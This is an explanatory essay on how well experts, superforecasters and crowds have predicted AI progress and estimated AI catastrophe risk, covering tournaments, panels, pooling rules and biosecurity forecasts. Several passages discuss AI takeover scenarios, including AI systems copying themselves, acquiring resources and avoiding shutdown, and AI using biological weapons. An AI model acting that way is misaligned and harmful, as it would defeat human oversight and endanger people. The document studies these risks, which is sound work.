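As supporters of pooling would expect, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. A typical participant was in turn far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other a continuation of the current trend. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. Many questions favoured these rules because they were about unlikely events that didn't happen or figures that change slowly, so the rules' success doesn't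 show that a trend line would have predicted the AI results.

### A monthly panel of experts

In June 2025 the institute began a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For most quantities, panellists give a middle estimate and a range, and they explain their reasoning in writing. The institute pays prizes for accuracy and good explanations.

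Most of the panel's questions are about 2027, 2030 or 2040, so few have resolved, but AI progress has already outpaced some of the forecasts. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader's comment on the post points out that the set had only 15 problems. The best models had each solved one, the experts' 2026 forecast amounted to solving two, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

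The panel also forecast the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. This is the length of software task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, panellists predicted the longest horizon at 80% success that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from an actual horizon of 1.5 hours at the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's forecast. One further doubling by December would take the horizon to almost twice what the experts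 expected. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Forecasts that events have already exceeded give a biased picture, however, because events can prove a forecast for 2030 too low years in advance but can't prove it too high until 2030. For example, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from 0.27% in late 2024. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on the panel, expected 2.2%. If the experts were too optimistic, that won't be clear until the 2027 figures are in.

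### The Millennium Prize question

In summer 2025 Murphy and colleagues asked the panel how likely AI was to solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, without AI. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and superforecasters and the public gave similar figures.

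On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's AI, Claude. Two organisations behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it as correct the next day, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In September OpenAI had announced a solution to another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, which the Clay Institute described as "apparently" settled, according to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*. AI had therefore done within about 16 months what the median expert had given a one-in-five chance of happening in five and a half years.

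The question has not formally resolved. It resolves as yes if there are credible reports by the Clay Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one with substantial AI help. The help counts as substantial only if most of a panel of five mathematicians agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that the solution probably could not have been produced without it. Alpöge has said that Claude often "outpaced" him, so the proof should pass that test.

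It is harder to decide what counts as a report by the Clay Institute. Under its prize rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, remain published for at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians. If the question follows those rules, neither of the 2026 results can count before late 2028. The institute took more than seven years to award the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, and a similar delay would rule out 2030 as well.

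But the question doesn't mention awarding a prize. On 4 December 2026 the institute called the announcement of a formally checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis an event of enormous historic importance, but insisted that the evaluation not be rushed (NewsNowGR's *Ενημέρωση για τα Προβλήματα της Χιλιετίας* carries the statement in Greek translation). A lenient judge could treat that statement as a credible report, though a strict one would wait.

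The table shows average Brier scores over the three dates under each reading. Mayland forecast 2%, 40% and 80%, and he explains these forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

| Dates that resolve as yes | Median expert | Mayland |
|---|---|---|
| 2027, 2030 and 2040 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 2030 and 2040 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
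| 2040 only | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The same expert forecasts are poor under the first reading and excellent under the last. Some panellists deliberately forecast the institute's procedure rather than the mathematics. Mayland, for example, gave 2027 only a 2% chance because of the two-year rule.

Other panellists gave low forecasts for reasons that were wrong under any reading. Many doubted that the current kind of AI could produce the new ideas these problems needed, and several thought doing so would take entirely new architectures. One expert wrote that AI could get new results only by applying known techniques, and that top mathematicians would find those results very easy. In June 2025 the Clay Institute's president said AI was very far from contributing anything serious to the problems.

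Panellists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company might solve one of the problems within a year and a half. Mayland called this statement the biggest influence on his forecast, although he had to judge whether it was a boast. Hassabis was wrong about which company would solve one first, but OpenAI's announcement came only about two months after his deadline.

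A smaller crowd on Metaculus was also slow to expect a solution, though its question was stricter. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work by itself and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, the median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. Alpöge's proof may not count because he guided the work.

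### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters who already expected rapid progress did better over a single year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, reviewed predictions for 2025 from 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Quantity | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
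|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
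| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the seven questions, too low on three and too high on two. Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On average, 81% of the ranges for the five test scores contained the answer, close to the intended 80%, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did.

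Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median probability of an increase was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. According to Epoch AI, respondents particularly underestimated how much a model could help a beginner create a chemical, biological or nuclear threat.

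People who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted benchmark results slightly more accurately than those who expected them sooner, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly because of pooling. During the survey, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median from afterwards was about 10% too high. These errors offset each other, so the pooled forecast was almost exactly right.

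### One mistake or many?

Astral Codex Ten reports that some forecasting specialists see nothing unusual in the underestimates. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will sometimes give a 5% chance to something that then happens. AI's abilities also tend to improve together, so a series of misses may amount to a single miss.

The 2022 tournament shows how much this matters. If its four AI questions had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would give all four outcomes a joint chance of

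0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = 0.00003

or about 1 in 32,000. If all four had depended entirely on the same burst of progress, the joint chance would be as high as the smallest of the four, 2.3%, or 1 in 43. For the experts, the equivalent figures are 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. With strongly correlated questions, then, the experts' record looks like an ordinary miss, and the superforecasters' looks poor but not absurd.

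Forecasters kept underestimating AI progress, which a single surprise can't explain. After a surprise, they should start from the new, higher level, and their next forecasts should be too high about as often as too low. Yet in summer 2026, a year after AI reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

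AI specialists also underestimated the pace of progress. METR investigated Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company's AI was improving at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

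### Base rates in a fast-changing field

A second explanation is that forecasters, and superforecasters in particular, relied on base rates in a field where the past is a poor guide.

The Millennium Prize forecasts fit this explanation strikingly well. Between 2000 and 2025, mathematicians solved one of the seven problems. If solutions arrive at random at an average of one every 25 years, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

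1 − e^(−t/25)

Extrapolating from the record of one solution in 25 years, and counting from mid-2025, gives a probability of 9.5% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The median expert's forecasts were 10%, 20% and 60%. For the first two dates, someone who ignored AI and only counted past solutions would have given almost the same answers. The match may be partly a coincidence, because experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least 50% for 2030 and another quarter gave 10% or less. But Murphy and colleagues found that many panellists with low forecasts cited the past record, while those with high forecasts mostly ignored it or argued that AI had changed the situation.

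The record also supports more than one base rate. Mayland objected that the problems are about 100 years old on average, much older than the prize. One solution per century would give only 5% by 2030. His final forecast was 40% because he gave more weight to what AI companies were saying and to the chance of very powerful AI by 2040.

But base rates can't be the whole explanation. The participants in the 2022 tournament expected too much change in hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't just assuming that the world would stay the same. Extrapolating past growth wasn't enough either. Many of Epoch AI's forecasters expected AI companies' revenue to double or triple in a year, as it had before. Revenue grew 4.8 times, so even a forecast that tripled the correct starting point of $6.4 billion would have been too low, at $19.2 billion.

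### Were the questions badly chosen?

Forecasters might also have looked worse than they were because they had to predict benchmark scores. Tournament organisers and AI companies both like benchmarks because anyone can check the score, but companies can also train their models on similar problems. Scores may therefore rise faster than AI's usefulness in ordinary work, where tasks are messier and success is harder to judge.

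In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts of AI's usefulness have been too high. He compares data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with extrapolations of METR's time horizon and with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than either projected. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, which rests mainly on an index of benchmark scores, because AI can improve faster on tests than on real work.

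The time horizon is also an imprecise target for forecasts. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 50% success to be 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The range was so wide because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the test. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than those that take half an hour, but that longer tasks do get harder beyond that point. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extended the early trend would have treated the two as equally difficult.

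Ambiguous wording can make a forecast hard to interpret. The panel's question about the general pace of AI asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description. The average expert answered 23%. That is a predicted share of votes, but the first report presented it as a 23% chance of rapid progress. An expert could have given that answer whether they were certain of the share or merely guessing. The institute later corrected its wording.

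The most plausible explanation for these errors is that forecasters shared one mistaken assumption, that AI would soon run into difficulties it had not yet met, and that relying on base rates made the errors worse. Poor questions can explain some of the misses on benchmarks, and the two-year rule can explain some of the low forecasts about the Millennium Prize. But no company could produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by training its model to score well on a test. The misses on revenue are also hard to explain this way, since revenue reflects what customers are willing to pay, and those forecasts were further off than most of the benchmark forecasts.

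### Why a larger pool would not have helped

Averaging forecasts can't remove an error that everyone shares. Suppose people's forecasts of a test score share a bias of 20 percentage points too low, and each person also makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 15 points. One person's typical error is then √(20² + 15²), or 25 points, and the typical error of the mean of 100 people's forecasts is still just over 20 points.

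Some methods for improving pooled forecasts would have made this one worse. Extremising by a factor of 2 would have turned the experts' 20% chance of an AI-assisted Millennium solution by 2030 into about 6%. Adding AI forecasters would not have helped much either, since they gave the same 5% as the top human forecasters in summer 2026. These AI forecasters learn from what people have written, and some, such as Metaculus's own bots, also have instructions to favour the status quo.

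A developer can't easily correct this by telling the AI to take a different view. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that when a forecasting AI is told to pretend it expects very rapid progress, it gives higher numbers on every question about AI without really working out what that progress would lead to.

Forecasters have started to revise their assumptions. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel estimated AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters were more sceptical than experts about AI benchmarks in 2022, but by spring 2026 their median forecast was that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2028, two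 years earlier than the experts' median. Forecasters could also revise too far, as they did when they overestimated FrontierMath scores after seeing o3's results.

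## Can crowds estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe?

The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament disagreed much more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe than about how fast it would improve. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts, which Hadshar summarised with the Forecasting Research Institute.

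| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 (4%) was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. They evidently believed an AI that killed a tenth of humanity might well go on to kill nearly everyone.

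Experts also gave higher figures than superforecasters for other dangers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, compared with 9% for the median superforecaster. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about how fragile the world is, and knowledge of AI can't settle that.

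The participants with low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult. They said that millions of people live in remote places, that an AI would have little reason to hunt them down, and that governments would regulate AI or fight back. Those with high estimates replied that an AI could use biological weapons or technologies nobody has invented yet, and might need to succeed only once. They also expected companies to give AI control of important systems for the sake of efficiency.

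Four months of discussion barely changed anyone's mind, even though the organisers paid people for persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of being proved embarrassingly wrong. Some participants gave the more ordinary reason that they had to argue in comment threads with mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply.

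### Twenty-two people who disagreed

In April and May 2023 the institute followed up with a smaller study that involved more discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended some of the concerned participants.

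The sceptics and concerned participants forecast the chance of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that leaves either fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years. Over eight weeks they debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each sceptic had a video call with a concerned participant in which they summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

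The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because in a survey at the end each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group did. The two groups also gave similar chances that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas (90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants).

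Concerned and sceptical participants disagreed much more about how soon AI would become dangerous than about whether it eventually would. The median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the two groups gave similar chances (40% and 30%) of at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both are base rates, and there is no record of past AI takeovers to help choose between them.

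### What could settle the argument by 2030?

The participants and organisers suggested about 250 events that might change people's minds by 2030. They turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and studied four in more depth. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was, and how likely they would think a catastrophe was if the event happened.

The most useful question was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

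| Finding by the end of 2030 | Blake's estimate of catastrophe | Yael's estimate of catastrophe | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| AI has these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| AI does not have them | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the discovery a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. Averaging their log-odds gives 22%, so the gap they should expect after 2030 is about

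0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points

That is about one point less than the current gap. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure of disagreement and estimate the reduction at about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points.

Even this may overstate how much the question can narrow the gap. If we use Yael's own 31.5% probability of the discovery, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because consistent forecasters can't expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction. The gap narrows on average only because Blake thinks the discovery is less likely than Yael does.

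Other questions did less to bring the groups together. Faster US economic growth would not change the median participant's risk estimate in either group. Whether AI solved new mathematical problems mattered very little, so the proofs of 2026 probably haven't changed the disagreement much. Each group would pay most attention to a change of mind on its own side, the sceptics if superforecasters became more worried and the concerned participants if leading AI safety researchers became less worried. The sceptics said they wouldn't change their forecasts at all in response to the safety researchers.

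The project tested its questions one at a time, so several surprises together might have a larger effect. The size of the original gap is also weak evidence about experts and superforecasters in general, because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly.

### Forecasts that nobody can score in time

A forecast for 2100 can't resolve as "no" until 2100, and if humanity dies out before then, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. The earlier years provide almost no evidence either. Suppose someone thinks the tournament's experts and superforecasters are equally likely to have the right estimates. If no AI catastrophe happens by the end of 2030, Bayes's theorem raises their confidence in the superforecasters to

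0.9999 / (0.9999 + 0.9965) = 50.1%

Even if there is no catastrophe by 2050, it rises only to 51.1%. AI forecasters face the same problem, because their track records come from questions that resolve within months or a few years.

Accuracy on nearer events has not helped to identify whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others. This is partly because the resolved questions covered a mixture of subjects, including climate technology. Also, people who disagreed about extinction often agreed about the next few years, so near-term outcomes gave little evidence of who was right.

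### Rewarding people for predicting one another

The tournament rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts of distant events, a method called reciprocal scoring. In theory, careful forecasters who can't coordinate should do best by working out what the evidence supports and expecting others to do the same.

People with good reciprocal scores were less worried about AI. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median chance of 1.82% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. The top fifth of experts gave a median of 3%, a quarter of the figure for all AI experts. For extinction, the medians were 0.088% and 0.24%, respectively.

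The lower estimates are not necessarily right. The top fifth of experts contained only five people. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and that they were no better than experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have discussed many forecasts with one another, so they may simply know how their friends think.

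Reciprocal scoring also penalises unusual views, even correct ones. People tend to assume that others think as they do, and Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's forecasts. If every participant made the same mistake and knew that the others did, they would all get perfect scores. There is some evidence that people with good reciprocal scores also forecast near-term events well, but nobody knows whether this extends to events many decades away.

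### Asking what would happen if AI advanced quickly

Conditional questions can show where a disagreement lies. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or had transformed the world as much as such systems would. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The starting figures differ slightly from those above because not everyone answered this survey. The experts' estimate was still six times as high, so the groups disagreed about how dangerous such AI would be as well as whether it would arrive.

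The newest comparable forecasts also depend on how fast AI progresses. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about a catastrophe with the same threshold of 10% of humanity, under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts.

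| Progress up to 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, so AI accounted for most of the estimated risk. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to provoke a response before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity.

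The panel also forecast a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave this a 70% chance, experts 62% and the public 35%, so superforecasters are not sceptical of every kind of AI harm. This question is also more likely to resolve early enough to be useful, because the median expert and superforecaster thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of happening by 2035.

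Turning the experts' conditional forecasts into a single estimate requires the probability of rapid progress. If the two scenarios were the only possibilities and rapid progress had a 25% chance, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 would be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. If rapid progress had a 75% chance, the chance of catastrophe would be 8%.

The 23% that the panel's 2025 report first presented as the chance of rapid progress can't supply that probability, because it was a predicted share of panellists' votes. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, 90% of the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, 20% will still choose "rapid". The expected share is then

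0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The institute scored the question by squared error, and an expert who wanted to minimise that should answer 36%. An expert who wanted to minimise the average size of the error should answer 20%, the share in the more likely case. Both answers differ from the expert's own probability of 23%.

One superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too. The institute defended the format because people may disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. It also pointed out that its main findings rested on other evidence. As a solution, titotal proposes asking experts for both their own probability and a prediction of the panel's votes. Most readers want to know the experts' own probabilities, although only the vote predictions can be scored.

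### When the condition comes true early

Conditional forecasts can show policymakers what to watch for, but only if the forecasters have a good idea of when it will happen. For its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about epidemics that people cause by accident or on purpose. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that one would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

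Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it.

Taken literally, the experts' answers meant that the risk was now five times as high as they had thought. But when the institute surveyed 77 forecasters and experts later in 2025, their median for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. This suggests that when people say an event would make them much more worried, their answer may not predict how worried they will be when it happens. It doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because the samples were different, though the two surveys may have included some of the same people.

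A laboratory trial also gave good reason not to treat the test result as a fivefold increase in danger. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the trial, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models from mid-2025, some of which had their biological safeguards removed.

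| Novices completing all three main tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters had underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and then overestimated how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory. The superforecasters came closest to the trial's results and the virologists did worst, though with so few forecasters the difference could be due to chance. The trial was also small. Its percentages correspond to about five people succeeding without AI and four with it, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. AI has also improved a great deal since the trial.

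After seeing the results, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median estimate of the risk from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their estimates moved closer together. The experiment had given them results to agree on, which the existential risk tournament could not do. But they had also seen one another's forecasts, which can make people agree without making them more accurate.

The forecasts were perhaps most useful for comparing policies. In the first study, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Even if all these figures are too high or too low, their ratio indicates that experts expected the safeguards to remove most of the added risk.

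### How pooling changes the answer

For small probabilities, the pooling rule can matter more than the choice of forecasters. Suppose five people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 12.3% and the median is 1%. Averaging their log-odds (−6.91, −5.29, −4.60, −2.20 and 0) gives −3.80, which converts to a probability of about 2.2%.

An organiser could therefore use the same five answers to report either the experts' or the superforecasters' figure from the 2022 tournament. The table shows how changing one answer affects each rule's result.

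| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 12.3% | 1% | 2.2% |
| The same without the 50% | 2.9% | 0.75% | 0.9% |
| The same five, with 0.0001% in place of 0.1% | 12.3% | 1% | 0.6% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest forecast, which contributes 10 of the 12.3 percentage points. Lowering the lowest forecast from one in a thousand to one in a million barely changes the mean, but it cuts the estimate from averaging log-odds by almost three-quarters. Making either forecast more extreme would not change the median. Extremising makes the choice of method even more important, since a factor of 2 would turn 2.2% into 0.05%.

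The right pooling rule depends on why people disagree. If the five hold rival theories and an organiser has no idea which is correct, each theory should get a weight of one-fifth, which gives the mean. If they are all reading the same evidence and making random errors of judgement, the average of log-odds or the median makes more sense, because it stops one large error from dominating. The disagreement in the 22-person collaboration looks more like a conflict between rival theories, which favours the mean, but only if the number of people who hold a theory is a fair measure of how likely it is to be true.

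In that collaboration, the median depended on how many people the organisers chose to recruit from each side. They recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%, so the median of all 22 was 2.2%. The mean was about 12%. A few more sceptics would have brought the median to 2% or less, and a few more concerned participants would have raised it to at least 2.4%, even if nobody had learned anything new about AI.

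### How the wording changes tiny probabilities

How an organiser asks for a very small probability can change the answer even more than the pooling rule does. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. It then asked for the chance in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of unlikely events, such as dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000). The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The median for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million.

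People without a firm view were probably influenced by how the question was asked. A request for a percentage suggests a number between 1 and 99, while an example about lightning suggests a very small one. Because the format and the examples changed together, we can't tell from the survey which had more influence, or which answer was closer to people's real beliefs.

An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, since most of the experts had already thought about these risks and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is reasonable, but even an effect a thousand times smaller than the one on the public could change an estimate severalfold. An organiser could test for it by asking the same experts in both formats and comparing their answers.

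Careless answers are another problem, because people have much more room to err upwards than downwards when a probability is near zero. If 99 people say 0.001% and one person says 10% without much thought, the mean is about 0.1%, a hundred times the answer everyone else gave. The median is still 0.001%, which is a good reason to use it for surveys of the public.

### Who chooses to take part

The tournament's experts may not have been typical of their profession, since taking part meant spending months arguing about the end of the world for little or no pay. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and includes many people who worry about AI. Only 9% of the superforecasters had. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed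 may have been unusually interested in extreme risks.

Forecasters with good records don't always give low estimates either. In 2022, Samotsvety, a small group of such forecasters, put the chance that AI would escape human control and take over by 2100 at 25%. The group got this figure by dropping the highest and lowest answers and averaging the log-odds of the rest. The 11 individual forecasts ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The pooled figure was 14% among the five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining.

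That is still far above the superforecasters' 2.13% for a catastrophe, though the questions differ. An AI takeover would not have to kill a tenth of humanity, and Samotsvety's question assumed that no other catastrophe came first. Its members had also read and discussed a long report arguing that AI might seek power, which may have informed them or made their errors more alike. The two groups show that forecasters chosen for their record on short-range questions can give very different answers about AI, depending on which ones an organiser recruits.

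People who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe can still agree about what to do. When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different catastrophic risks, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. One sceptic in the later collaboration wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Estimates of 2% and 12% can both justify more safety research, but they may lead to different decisions about a costly measure such as a long pause in AI development.

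## Can crowds find dangers in AI systems that experts miss?

Forecasters can estimate the chance of a danger only after somebody has thought of it. Crowd search is better suited to finding new dangers. Foldit's players, for example, exposed a fault in Rosetta that its professional users had missed.

Supporters of public testing expect the same to happen with AI. Anyone who can write a sentence can test a chatbot, and people with different jobs and backgrounds will try things that a company's own staff wouldn't. Austin Carson, who helped organise a large public test in 2023, makes this argument in KQED's report on the event. Yang and Sandberg add that small, persistent groups have often been the first to warn of dangers, as Clair Patterson's network did with lead pollution and a few atmospheric chemists did with damage to the ozone layer. But those people were scientists, so these cases support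 listening to dissenting specialists more than recruiting large numbers of laypeople.

### What a crowd needs

Yang and Sandberg also describe a contest to find ten weather balloons placed around the United States. The winning team took less than nine hours, partly because it rewarded people for recruiting likely spotters as well as for spotting balloons. Balloons are well suited to crowd search because anyone nearby can see one, a second person can check the report, and a balloon that nobody finds does no harm.

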